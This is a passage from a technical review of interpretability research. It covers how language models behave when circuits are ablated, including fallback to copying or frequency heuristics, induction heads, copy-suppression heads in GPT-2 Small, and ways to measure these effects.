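The two ablations are identical on every measure that compares only 4 and 3. Necessity is 1.67 for both, which looks like a strong reversal, but the model answers 8 after ablation B. Entropy also differs little between them. The rank, probability and log-odds of 3 differ most clearly. The log-odds rise by 4.8 after ablation A and fall slightly after ablation B.

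The probability of 3 rises after ablation A even though its logit stays at 6, so a higher probability is not evidence of suppression.

### What share of the errors fit the heuristic

Over a set of prompts, the most direct measure of fallback is

heuristic share = wrong answers that match the heuristic / all wrong answers

The counts below are invented, for 100 counting prompts whose answers are all single digits.

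| State of the model | Right | Heuristic's answer | Other wrong answers | Heuristic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| After ablation A | 20 | 68 | 12 | 85% |
| After ablation B | 20 | 6 | 74 | 7.5% |

The intact model's share of 60 per cent is based on five errors, so the percentages have to be reported with their counts. The share also needs a baseline. If the 80 wrong answers after ablation B had been spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, about 9 would have matched the heuristic by chance, so the 6 that did match are no evidence of fallback. A matched random control is a better baseline, because damaged models don't spread their errors evenly.

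The measurement has to count errors across the whole vocabulary. In a forced choice between the right token and the heuristic's token, the share of errors that match the heuristic is always 100 per cent. This matters a lot for the early Pythia model, whose highest-scoring token was almost never one of the two names.

### Repetition in generated text

If the suspected heuristic is copying, a researcher can let the ablated model write several tokens and measure how much it repeats itself. One simple local repetition rate is

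repetition rate = generated tokens that also occur among the previous w tokens / all generated tokens

where w is a window of, say, three tokens. If the model continues "1 2 3" with "3 3 3 3 3", the rate is 100 per cent. If it continues with "8 8 8 8 8", the rate is 80 per cent, even though 8 has nothing to do with the prompt. A high rate is therefore weak evidence that the model is copying from the prompt.

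Ablating part of a real model can make its output break down. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found small sets of parameters that can predict the next token from the current one on their own. Removing such a set made the model write incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. Removing a random set of the same size hardly affected its general performance, so the damage was specific to those parameters.

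Intact models repeat themselves too. In *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation* (2021), GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on short stories, continued stories by always choosing the most probable token. By a stricter measure than the one above, 35.4 per cent of consecutive sentences were exact repetitions. Ablation can also reduce repetition. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing induction heads made generated text less repetitive, but removing random heads also did so to some extent.

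The first generated token is the clearest evidence of which rule the model is following. Once the model has written a second 3 after "1 2 3", the first 3 is followed by another 3, so the induction rule and "repeat the last number" both predict 3. Later tokens therefore don't distinguish the two rules.

### N-gram rules as reference distributions

Some simple rules predict a whole distribution over the vocabulary, so a researcher can measure how close the ablated model's distribution is to the rule's. The usual examples are n-gram rules, which predict the next token from counts in the training data. A unigram rule ignores the prompt and gives each token its overall frequency. A bigram rule uses only the current token, and a 4-gram rule uses the last three.

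Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, builds a larger family of rules by keeping each token of the context, dropping it, or replacing it with a wildcard that matches any token. If a rule keeps every word of "the tired dog", the probability it gives to a next token t is

P(t) = count("the tired dog" followed by t) / count("the tired dog" followed by any token)

A rule that drops "tired" from "the tired dog" counts what followed "the dog". A rule that replaces "tired" with a wildcard pools what followed "the tired dog", "the brown dog" and every other phrase of the form "the ___ dog". For contexts of up to seven tokens, dropping and replacing tokens gives 378 distinct rules.

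The counts require suitable text. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) estimated unigram distributions for four model families from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They counted tokens with each model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and kept only the most frequent 70 per cent of the vocabulary because counts for rare tokens are unreliable. The Pile was Pythia's training data, but it can only stand in for the training data of a model such as Llama.

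Nguyen measures the distance between the model's distribution p and the rule's distribution q by

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

This variational distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(t) log(q(t) / p(t))

The KL divergence is infinite if p gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under q. N-gram rules give zero probability to every continuation missing from the training data, so the rule has to be q and the model p. Even then, a few extreme values can dominate an average over many prompts. Nguyen also considered the largest difference in probability for any single token. That measure is small whenever both distributions are spread over many tokens, even if they favour different ones, so an untrained model would appear close to many bad rules.

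If the intact model's distribution replaces the rule's, the KL divergence measures how much the ablation changed the prediction overall, whether or not the change favours the heuristic. In the invented example, this divergence is 2.7 bits for ablation A and 7.0 bits for ablation B.

The table below compares the invented example with four rules, whose probabilities are also invented.

| Rule | "4" | "3" | "8" | "the" | Distance from intact | Distance from A | Distance from B |
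|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 4% | 5% | 3% | 88% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Bigram (after "3") | 30% | 10% | 5% | 55% | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 4-gram (after "1 2 3") | 95% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Repeat the last number | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

Ablation A brings the model's predictions close to those of the copying rule, "repeat the last number", while ablation B leaves them far from those of all four rules. A researcher who compared the model only with the n-gram rules would have missed the fallback. Those rules predict from counts in the training data, whereas the copying rule takes its answer from the prompt, so it has to be added as a separate reference.

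The intact model's predictions are very close to those of the 4-gram rule, but the model may not produce them by looking up counts. Nguyen makes the same point about real models and distinguishes describing a prediction from explaining it.

A researcher with enough rules to choose from can also easily find one that fits. On new children's stories, Nguyen picked whichever of the 378 rules came closest to each of the model's predictions. The chosen rule had the same top token as the model 78 per cent of the time. A fixed procedure that always used the longest ending of the context found in the training data, up to seven tokens, matched the model's top token 56.7 per cent of the time. A fallback claim is much more convincing if the researcher names the rule before running the ablation.

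Rules can also resemble one another. Early in training, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the divergence between models' predictions and bigram probabilities fell while the models were still learning unigram frequencies. The fall mostly reflected the overlap between the two rules, because a model that has learned only unigram frequencies is already about as close to the bigram rule as the unigram rule is. The distances between the rules themselves are therefore worth reporting.

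Chang and Bergen instead correlate a model's surprisals with those of the bigram rule, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. Intact GPT-2 and Pythia models already had correlations of 0.58 to 0.74, so an ablated model would need a clearly higher correlation to suggest a fallback to bigrams. The measure also leaves out the probabilities of all other tokens, including the heuristic's answer whenever that answer is wrong.

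A shift towards the unigram rule is the hardest to interpret. It fits the definition of fallback, since "predict common tokens" is a simple rule, but many kinds of damage could cause it by depriving the model of information about the prompt. A change in the model's confidence can also change the divergence between its predictions and the token frequencies. In GPT-2 Small, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that ablating neurons that regulate entropy changed this divergence more than ablating neurons that act through token frequencies.

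Liu and colleagues offer a more specific measure. They write the model's prediction as

p(t) ∝ u(t)^λ × L(t)

where u(t) is the token's unigram probability and L(t) is the contribution of the context. The exponent λ measures how strongly the model relies on token frequencies. At λ = 1 they have their full weight, at 0 they have none, and below 0 common tokens are pushed down. In intact Llama models, λ fell as coherent text accumulated, rose when the text switched abruptly to another article, and stayed high when the tokens were in random order. A rise in λ after an ablation could therefore mean only that the model had lost access to its context. If a matched random control raises λ by as much, the shift towards common tokens is not specific to the circuit.

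## When the model copies or repeats earlier tokens

A shift towards common words can follow almost any kind of damage. Copying is easier to recognise, because the wrong token already appears in the prompt. Three experiments tested how removing attention heads affects copying, and at first sight their results conflict. In a sequence task, damaged models showed a slight tendency to repeat the last item. In free writing, GPT-2 Small repeated itself more after losing the heads that copy. In the third experiment, larger models switched from copying word for word to paraphrasing.

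### The components that continue a sequence

In their 2023 sequence experiment, Lan and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small short sentences such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March", and the model had to supply the next item. They used 1,536 prompts each for numerals, number words and months. The items ran only from 1 to 12 or from January to December, so the prompts contained few different sequences.

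The logit difference always used the last item in the prompt as the wrong token, so it compares the logits for continuing the sequence and for repeating that item.

To find the circuit, Lan and colleagues replaced components one at a time with their average output on prompts with random items, such as "8 1 4" instead of "1 2 3". They kept a component if replacing it lowered the score below 80 per cent of the intact model's. The table shows how much the logit difference fell when they removed one component from the otherwise intact model. In "head 4.4", the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

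| Component | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4.4 | Detects neighbouring items of a sequence | −13% | −52% | −54% |
| Head 7.11 | Brings information about the items to the last position | −47% | −62% | −47% |
| Head 9.1 | Promotes the item after the last one | −9% | −30% | −44% |
| MLP 9 | Does most of the step to the next item | −71% | −84% | −84% |

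The evidence for these roles varies in quality. Lan and colleagues tested head 4.4 on prompts in which the months were in order but the numerals were not. The head attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral, so it responds to order and not just to the type of word. Head 7.11 attended more to recent items than to early ones.

Head 9.1 attended almost entirely to the last item. When Lan and colleagues passed single numerals from 1 to 97 through it, the five tokens it promoted most included the next number 87 per cent of the time and the numeral itself 59 per cent of the time. The head therefore supports copying as well as counting, and removing it takes away some of the support for repeating the last item.

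After every removal in the table, the right answer still had a higher logit than the last item on average. Removing MLP 9 left between 16 and 29 per cent of the logit difference.

### What the model would answer if it stopped early

Lan and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer directly into logits, skipping the later layers. Their readouts for one prompt ending "Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in" were as follows.

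| After layer | Leading token | Rank of the last item (5) | Rank of the right answer (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | below third | below third |
| 6 | 5 | first | below third |
| 7 | 3 | second | below third |
| 8 | 5 | first | second |
| 9 | 6 | second | first |
| 10 | 6 | below third | first |
| 11 | 6 | below third | first |

After layers 6 and 8, the leading token is the last item, 5. From layer 9 onwards, it is the correct answer, 6. Lan and colleagues found this switch from the last item to the next in 1,531 of the 1,536 numeral prompts, 1,396 of the number-word prompts and 1,495 of the month prompts. In many of the exceptions, the correct answer appeared early. For instance, "September" was sometimes the leading token after layer 8. In others it appeared late, because the model produced "10" at layer 9 and "ten" only at layer 10.

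On single prompts, GPT-2 Small does not always move cleanly from repeating to counting. In the table, the leading token after layer 7 is 3, an earlier item rather than the last one. For "May June July August", the leading token was September after layer 6, December after layer 7, August after layer 8 and September again after layer 9.

The attention heads of layer 9, including head 9.1, also add their outputs between the readouts after layers 8 and 9, so the switch cannot be attributed to MLP 9 alone.

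A readout after layer 8 amounts to a zero ablation of everything in layers 9 to 11, so the readouts are direct evidence of a fallback to the last item, but only when all three layers are removed. Removing only MLP 9 leaves head 9.1 and layers 10 and 11 working, and they were enough to keep the right answer ahead on average.

### Larger removals and a weak lean towards repetition

A much larger ablation did make the average logit difference negative. Lan and colleagues kept only the 26 heads of the repeated-name circuit and all the MLP layers, then tested the model on sequences. The logit difference was −6.70% of the intact model's for numerals, −15.82% for number words and −9.20% for months.

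These figures are small. If the intact difference were 3, they would make the last item only about 1.2, 1.6 and 1.3 times as probable as the right answer.

The result is still useful because all the MLP layers were in place. MLP 9 evidently can't produce the next item without information from heads such as 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1, none of which belongs to the repeated-name circuit. The loss of so many heads isn't enough to explain the result, because when Lan and colleagues kept only the months circuit and tested it on number words, the score stayed positive, at 32 per cent.

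The slight lean towards the last item might come from that circuit's Name Mover Heads, which do the copying. The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no control that kept a random set of 26 heads.

After Lan and colleagues set the attention heads for month sequences in Llama-2-7B to zero, the model produced a numbered list that began "January, February, February, March". The repetition is clearer in the numbering, which ran 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Five of its seven steps repeated the previous number, compared with two of seven for the months.

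Removing the heads for the other two kinds of sequence did not cause repetition. Without the heads for numerals, the list stopped at June, and without those for number words, it stopped at February. Removing 86 random heads left the months in the right order in 47 of 50 trials. The evidence for repetition therefore comes from one answer to one prompt, after one of three ablations.

Lan and colleagues ran a larger test in the same model, with 50 prompts of each type. Removing the heads for month sequences made the model fail on 98 per cent of simple counting prompts, against 3 per cent for 100 random heads. On sequences with steps of two, such as "2 4 6", the figures were 100 and 7.7 per cent. The published measure, the "percentage destroyed", counts only whether an answer was wrong, so the results don't show whether the model repeated the last number, added one or made some other error.

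The few wrong answers that Lan and colleagues printed from a smaller ablation are not repetitions. After they removed three important heads, Llama-2-7B gave November instead of May as the month nine months after August, and 12 September instead of 14 September as the date 26 days after 19 August. A copying rule would have given August in the first case. The dates were often wrong by only a few days, which looks more like imprecise arithmetic than a switch to another rule.

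### More repetition without the heads that copy

In an informal project published online, an independent researcher found that removing induction heads from GPT-2 Small made its output less varied. One would expect the opposite, because induction heads copy from earlier text.

The project began with a single prompt, "The capital of India is". The intact model continued with "home", and the model without its induction heads continued with "India". The researcher then tested a larger set of prompts. Removing the six strongest induction heads raised the local repetition rate of the generated text, averaged over several window sizes, by 0.3065. Removing randomly chosen non-induction heads lowered it by 0.0170.

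Removing about four heads produced the largest rise, and removing more produced a smaller one. Removing a single head usually made little difference. The effect also appeared in GPT-2 Medium but was weaker.

In the project, restoring original activations in the ablated model recovered 96.5 per cent of the change in repetition. This result is less informative than it looks. If those activations are the outputs of the removed heads, restoring them undoes the ablation, so a figure near 100 per cent is almost guaranteed.

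A model can still copy after losing its top induction heads, which explains part of the puzzle. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much a model's predictions improve when it sees a block of random tokens a second time, an improvement that can come only from copying the first block. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced this improvement by between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent, depending on the model, and by 4.7 per cent in GPT-2 Medium. The six heads in the repetition project may not be exactly the same ones.

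Copying is hard to remove cleanly even with a much larger ablation. In the study, removing 184 of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads eliminated the whole gain, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. On average, the model then gave the actual next token about 120 times less probability than before. An ablation that large breaks the model generally, so it would be a poor way to look for a fallback.

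*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives similar evidence for single heads. Setting the strongest induction head to zero had a weak or statistically unclear effect on copying in the GPT-2 family, but a significant effect in three other small models. Removing the MLP layer beside the head often had an equal or larger effect. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the MLP layer lowered the study's copying score by 2.16, while removing the head lowered it by 1.41. The repetition project left out the MLP layers, so its results cannot show whether they keep the repetition going.

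### Do weakened models simply loop?

The extra repetition after an ablation could come from feedback between the model and its own output, rather than from a separate copying rule. Small language models often get stuck in loops when they generate text, because each repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely. Any ablation that makes the model worse at finding a good next word could push it into a loop sooner.

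Removing random heads did not increase repetition, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. However, the control removed the same number of heads without matching the damage. Induction heads probably contribute more to ordinary prediction than the average head, so the two ablations may have weakened the model to very different degrees. A fairer control would use random heads whose removal raises the loss on ordinary text by as much as removing the induction heads does.

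The project's entropy results don't show whether the model was falling back on copying or was stuck in a loop. Overall entropy rose slightly after the six heads were removed, so the repetition did not start because the model's predictions had become more confident. A weakened model would also tend to have higher entropy. The peak at four heads is equally ambiguous. The researcher suggests that a little damage causes repetition and more damage makes the output too random for any pattern, which fits both explanations about equally well.

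The "India" example is the best evidence against looping because it concerns the first generated token, when the model has no output of its own to copy. But it is only one prompt, and the intact model did not answer it correctly either.

The 2025 finding that generated text becomes less repetitive without induction heads appears to contradict the project outright. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* took 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had fallen into a loop and removed induction heads at the point where each loop began. Removing the top 3 per cent, about 31 heads, was enough to reduce repetition sharply.

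The two results are compatible because the experiments had different starting conditions. All 100 texts already contained a loop, so a disturbance could only lower the number of loops or leave it unchanged. That would also explain why removing random heads reduced repetition to some extent. In the GPT-2 project, the heads were missing from the start, when most of the text had yet to be written. Induction heads could easily help sustain an existing loop and also help prevent one from starting.

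Repetition rose again when the 2025 study removed larger fractions of the induction heads, as one would expect if weakened models get stuck repeating themselves. The study also found broken outputs when it removed induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B during classification tasks, so at least some of these ablations did general damage.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set all the induction heads to zero in models that had to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had a small or negligible effect. Indifference or breakdown would produce chance accuracy. The result does not rule out a consistent wrong rule, but it gives no sign of one.

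On this evidence, looping could still explain the GPT-2 result. To distinguish looping from a real preference for copying, a researcher could give the intact and ablated models the same human-written passages and compare the probability each assigns to recently used tokens. Neither model's own output could then influence the result, so a higher probability in the ablated model would indicate a real preference for copying.

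### Losing the words and keeping the meaning

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identified its two kinds of copying head by transferring each head's output from a prompt containing something to copy into a prompt without it. Token-copying heads raised the probability of the next random token. Concept-copying heads raised the probability of the *second* token of a multi-token word before the model had written the first. The model reads "waxwing" in pieces, for example, so a head that promotes the later piece this early must carry information about the whole word.

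The researchers then replaced the strongest heads of each kind with their average output on ordinary documents. The main test was a list of ten words followed by a second list that the model had to complete. Depending on the task, the second list repeated the first, translated it into English, or gave synonyms or antonyms. Each task had 1,024 prompts. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
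|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | fails | survives |
| Copy English words | survives | survives |
| Translate | survives | falls |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | survives | falls |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because the remaining route can do it. Nonsense has no meaning, so only the token route can copy it.

When the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads and asked for a sentence to be repeated exactly, Llama-2-7B changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", dropped "not without pleasure" and moved "a kind of opalescent light" to the end. Llama-3-8B, asked to repeat a short Python loop, rewrote it as a list comprehension, which is more compact and gives the same result.

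The surviving behaviour here is the more abstract one, so it is not a fallback. After the reverse ablation, the model keeps the simpler ability to copy words but no longer translates them reliably. However, the translation results report only accuracy, so they do not establish that the model wrote the French word instead of the English one, which is the error a fallback to copying would produce.

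A separate experiment supports the claim that the concept-copying heads carry meaning. The researchers took these heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. Llama-2-7B then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese.

The paraphrases are weaker evidence than the task results because they are individual examples, and the researchers chose the number of heads to remove because it produced the effect without stopping copying altogether. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8B rewrote the Python code correctly. Pythia-6.9B's version of the sentence made a different claim, and when the researchers removed only 16 heads and supplied more of the opening, it copied the sentence almost word for word. Removing token-copying heads in Pythia also damaged translation, so the two routes seem less separate there.

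The same ablation gave very different results when the model had to repeat a plain list of words. Llama-2-7B used the words in new sentences, and Llama-3-8B copied the list but left out the numbers. OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none of the words. OLMo-2-7B wrote lines such as "English to French" and "French to English", and Pythia-6.9B repeatedly wrote "English-French dictionary".

Like GPT-2, Pythia became more repetitive after its token-copying heads were removed. But it repeated its own output rather than the list it had been asked to copy, which favours the looping explanation, at least in this case.

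### A test on pronouns

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-route idea to a task where copying the most recent pronoun gives the wrong answer. For example, a technician is "he" in the first sentence, a customer is "she" in the second, and the model must choose the technician's pronoun in the third. The correct pronoun is "he", but repeating the most recent one gives "she". A third rule, choosing the stereotypical pronoun for the occupation, can match either of these answers or differ from both.

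The researchers identified attention heads that link an occupation to its pronoun, and set those heads to zero at the last position of 50 new prompts.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
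| Gemma-2 9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

An accuracy of 0.16 is well below the one in three that a model would get by guessing among "he", "she" and "they". The errors in the two smaller OLMo models were therefore probably systematic, and the obvious explanation is that the models repeated the most recent pronoun. This is an inference, because Trinley and colleagues did not report which wrong pronouns the models chose. The effect also varies widely between models, and in Llama it was no larger than the effect of removing random heads.

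Trinley and colleagues also removed heads that seemed to copy the most recent pronoun token. Removing one such head in Qwen raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, and removing 21 in Llama raised it from 0.48 to 0.76. They concluded that the two routes compete and that removing one lets the other determine the output.

That reading is reasonable, but in the example prompt for this test, the technician's pronoun is also the most recent one. Copying it would give the right answer, so it isn't clear why removing the copying heads should help. In OLMo-2 1B and 7B, removing token-copying heads lowered accuracy.

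### What the three experiments share

In all three experiments, the model lost one method of using the earlier text but kept others. GPT-2 Small without its last layers still had the sequence's last number available but had not yet computed the next one. GPT-2 Small without its top induction heads could still copy by other methods. Llama without its token-copying heads could still recover a sentence's meaning. The output after an ablation depends on which method remains, and that method is not always the simplest.

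This describes the results better than "damaged models copy", and it also covers a case in which the surviving answer does not come from the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, where examples such as "2+2=5" teach the model to add one to every sum. Removing previous-token heads from Gemma-2 9B almost completely restored its default behaviour of ordinary addition. The model needed those heads to pick up the unusual rule from the examples, and without them it used the rule it had learned in training. This is a good example of fallback as defined here, since ordinary addition is simpler than off-by-one addition, but it involves no copying.

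The three experiments also share a weakness. None of them measured the copied token's logit separately from the correct token's. When Lan and colleagues' score went negative, the last item's logit may have risen, or it may have stayed the same while the correct answer's fell, so the score cannot distinguish suppression from outvoting.

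## Testing whether the circuit was suppressing the heuristic

When an ablation makes a model prefer the heuristic's token, there are four possible explanations:

- Suppression: the circuit was lowering the heuristic's token.
- Outvoting: the circuit was only adding to the right token.
- Recruitment: the components behind the heuristic become active, or much more active, only when the circuit is missing.
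- Artefact: the replacement vector, or a later component's reaction to it, creates the new answer.

### Why two logits cannot decide

Suppose that the intact model gives the right token a logit of 14, the heuristic's token 11 and an unrelated token 8.

| State of the model | Right | Heuristic | Unrelated | Right minus heuristic | Right minus unrelated | Heuristic minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
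| Intact | 14 | 11 | 8 | +3 | +6 | +3 |
| Suppressing circuit removed | 14 | 15 | 8 | −1 | +6 | +7 |
| Outvoting circuit removed | 10 | 11 | 8 | −1 | +2 | +3 |

The logit difference goes from +3 to −1 in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The probabilities hardly help either, because the heuristic's token ends up with 73 per cent in one case and 71 per cent in the other.

Looking at the two logits separately isn't enough, even though 15 is higher than 11, because logits have no fixed zero point. Subtracting 4 from each logit in the suppression row gives 10, 11 and 4, which represent the same prediction. The first two numbers now match the outvoting row, and only the unrelated token differs, at 4 instead of 8. Without a third token for comparison, a rise in the heuristic's score can't be distinguished from a fall in the right token's score.

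With z(u) as the logit of the unrelated token, the logit difference splits into two parts:

LD = [z(c) − z(u)] − [z(h) − z(u)]

The first bracket falls when the right token loses support, and the second rises when the heuristic's token gains support. A rise in the second rules out pure outvoting but is compatible with the other three explanations.

Dahiya and Blondin give a partial example from the early Pythia 160M model, which ranks the repeated name above the right one. They edited the prompt itself, replacing the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, and the logit difference improved by 0.833. The repeated name's logit fell by 0.681 and the right name's rose by 0.152, so most of the change seems to come from the repeated name. However, these are raw logits. If an unrelated name had also fallen by 0.4 between the two runs, the repeated name would have lost only 0.281 relative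 to it, and the right name would have gained 0.552.

The reference token should be of the same kind as the candidates. Suppose a circuit raises the logit of every name by 2 but also lowers John's by 2. Removing the circuit leaves John's logit unchanged relative to "the", which hides the suppression, but raises John's logit by 2 relative to another name. A single reference token's logit may also change for unrelated reasons, so it is safer to average over several names or numbers that do not occur in the prompt.

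The final normalisation step can also produce what looks like suppression. It divides the final vector by its standard deviation before the model computes the logits. If an ablation removes a large vector, the divisor shrinks and all the remaining gaps between logits widen. In the outvoting row, a divisor smaller by a quarter would widen the heuristic's lead over the unrelated token from 3 to 4, which could be mistaken for one point of suppression.

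The remedy is to hold the divisor at its value in the intact model. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* used this method to compare six "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons. Holding the divisor fixed did not significantly change the effect of ablating the random neurons, but it removed most of the effect for some of the entropy neurons. Those neurons write almost entirely to directions that barely affect the logits, so they act by enlarging the vector and therefore the divisor. Dividing by a positive number can narrow a gap between logits but cannot change its sign, so this mechanism cannot cause a reversal on its own, leaving aside constant bias terms.

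### How GPT-2 Small suppresses copying

The best-documented suppressor of a simple rule is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues describe copy suppression in three steps, using the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers promote "love" as the next token, L10H7 attends from the last position back to the earlier "love", and its output lowers that token's logit.

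*All's Fair in Love and Love*, an informal account of the project by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, reports that the model continues with "love" when the head is removed. It gives no logits for this prompt, and the answer could also change this way if the head had outvoted the heuristic instead of suppressing it. The evidence for suppression comes from the head's weights and its effects across a large body of text.

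#### The output calculation

The output calculation concerns the third step. It shows how a head that attends to a given token changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

output effects = W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

W_E holds the embedding of each token. The calculation includes MLP0, the model's first MLP layer, because later layers of GPT-2 Small identify tokens largely from its output. W_OV is the matrix the head applies to whatever it attends to, and W_U converts the result into logits. The product is a square table with a row and a column for each of the 50,257 tokens. The column for "love" lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends only to "love", and the diagonal entry is its effect on "love" itself.

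For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, and for 98.86 per cent it is among the most negative 5 per cent. The 84.70 per cent is a share of the vocabulary, not of any text. It is also calculated on the assumption that the head attends to one position, and that this position carries information about only one token.

McDougall and colleagues found a similar result on real text from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They took pairs of positions where the head's attention from one to the other exceeded 10 per cent. In 78.24 per cent of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten the head suppressed most.

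Many of the exceptions in the vocabulary are function words, such as "of", "that" and "the". The head also lowers close relatives of the token it attends to. In one example, it attends to "prisons" and lowers "prison". In a fallback experiment, the heuristic's token can therefore be a variant of the word in the prompt, with a different ending or a capital letter. A researcher who tracks only the exact token could miss it.

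#### The attention calculation

The second step needs a different matrix, W_QK, which determines where the head attends:

attention scores = W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

Each row now stands for a token the model is about to predict, represented by the vector that raises that token's logit, and each column stands for a token in the text. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.72 per cent of tokens. If the residual stream holds only the prediction "love", the head gives "love" a higher attention score than any other token in the vocabulary.

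GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might just match similar vectors. To check this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction vectors with the vectors the model uses for tokens it has read. The diagonal entries then stood out much less, which suggests the head specifically matches predictions to earlier tokens.

In a causal test, McDougall and colleagues restricted the head's input at the current position to the directions of the predicted tokens, and performance fell considerably. The head must therefore also use other information about the prompt. They name this as the main gap in their understanding of the head.

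#### How much of the head's behaviour this explains

The figure of 76.9 per cent comes from an ablation that removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. The researchers kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. They then compared the result with removing the head's direct effect on the logits altogether:

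share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head removed)

D is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, averaged over OpenWebText. A share of 76.9 per cent means that D with the reduced head is 23.1 per cent of what it would be with the head removed.

When McDougall and colleagues instead calculated that share from the absolute change in loss (surprisal) on each token, it was only 45 per cent. The same type of ablation preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a score above 50 per cent is weak evidence that a head is a copy suppressor. However, L10H7 scored highest, and the two weight calculations independently support the conclusion that it is a copy suppressor.

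In another test, the researchers sampled from the 5 per cent of cases in which the head helped prediction most. In 80 per cent of the samples, all three steps occurred: a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, the head attended strongly to that token, and the head's output lowered the model's prediction of it.

#### A suppressor can lower the right answer

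L10H7 lowers the logits of copied tokens whether or not they are correct. In the repeated-name task, the Name Mover Heads copy Mary, and L10H7 then attends to Mary and lowers that name's logit, though not by enough to change the answer. This works against the circuit, so removing L10H7 to look for a fallback to John would increase the logit difference in favour of Mary. On OpenWebText, the head reduced the loss on average, but it made the model's predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it improved.

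The label "suppressor" has to specify a token and a task. McDougall and colleagues found that heads which lower the prediction of "Mary" also tend to lower the induction rule's prediction on repeated random text. Such heads contain nothing specific to either task. If removing one makes a model copy more, the increase is evidence about copying in general and should not be attributed to the circuit for counting or for names.

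L10H7 might also contribute to the sequence results. In Lan and colleagues' readouts for "Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in", the number 5 ranked second after layer 9 and below third after layer 10, which contains L10H7. Copy suppression would produce such a drop, but so would a rise in the logits of other numbers, and ranks alone are not enough to tell which happened.

Suppression by a single strong head may occur mostly in small models. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but each head had a much smaller effect. In the repeated-name task, those models showed no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it. Their suppression may be spread over many heads. If so, testing one head at a time could easily miss it.

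### Common words, refusals and unwanted repeats

Single neurons can suppress whole classes of tokens. The "token-frequency neurons" that *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* identified in the last layer of three small models raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Their direction of action is

v(t) = log p(t) − average of log p over the vocabulary

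where p(t) is the token's share of the training text, so v is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. To find the neurons, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured the change in loss. They then restored the logits along v alone and measured it again. If the change mostly disappears, the neuron acts by shifting the balance between common and rare tokens.

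Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M lowers the probability of common tokens when it is active, which moves the model's output closer to the token frequency distribution. This is apparently because Pythia tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. Suppose "the" makes up 5 per cent of text, and the model gives it 9 per cent probability without the neuron and 6 per cent with it. Removing the neuron would then raise the probability of "the" from 6 to 9 per cent, further from its actual frequency.

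Whether this neuron suppresses a heuristic depends on how the researcher states it. The neuron suppresses "favour common words", but it does not suppress the unigram rule, because the output moves away from the unigram distribution when the neuron's activity falls to average. The published measurements cover loss, entropy and the output's distance from token frequencies, all of which can change without the model's answer becoming a common word.

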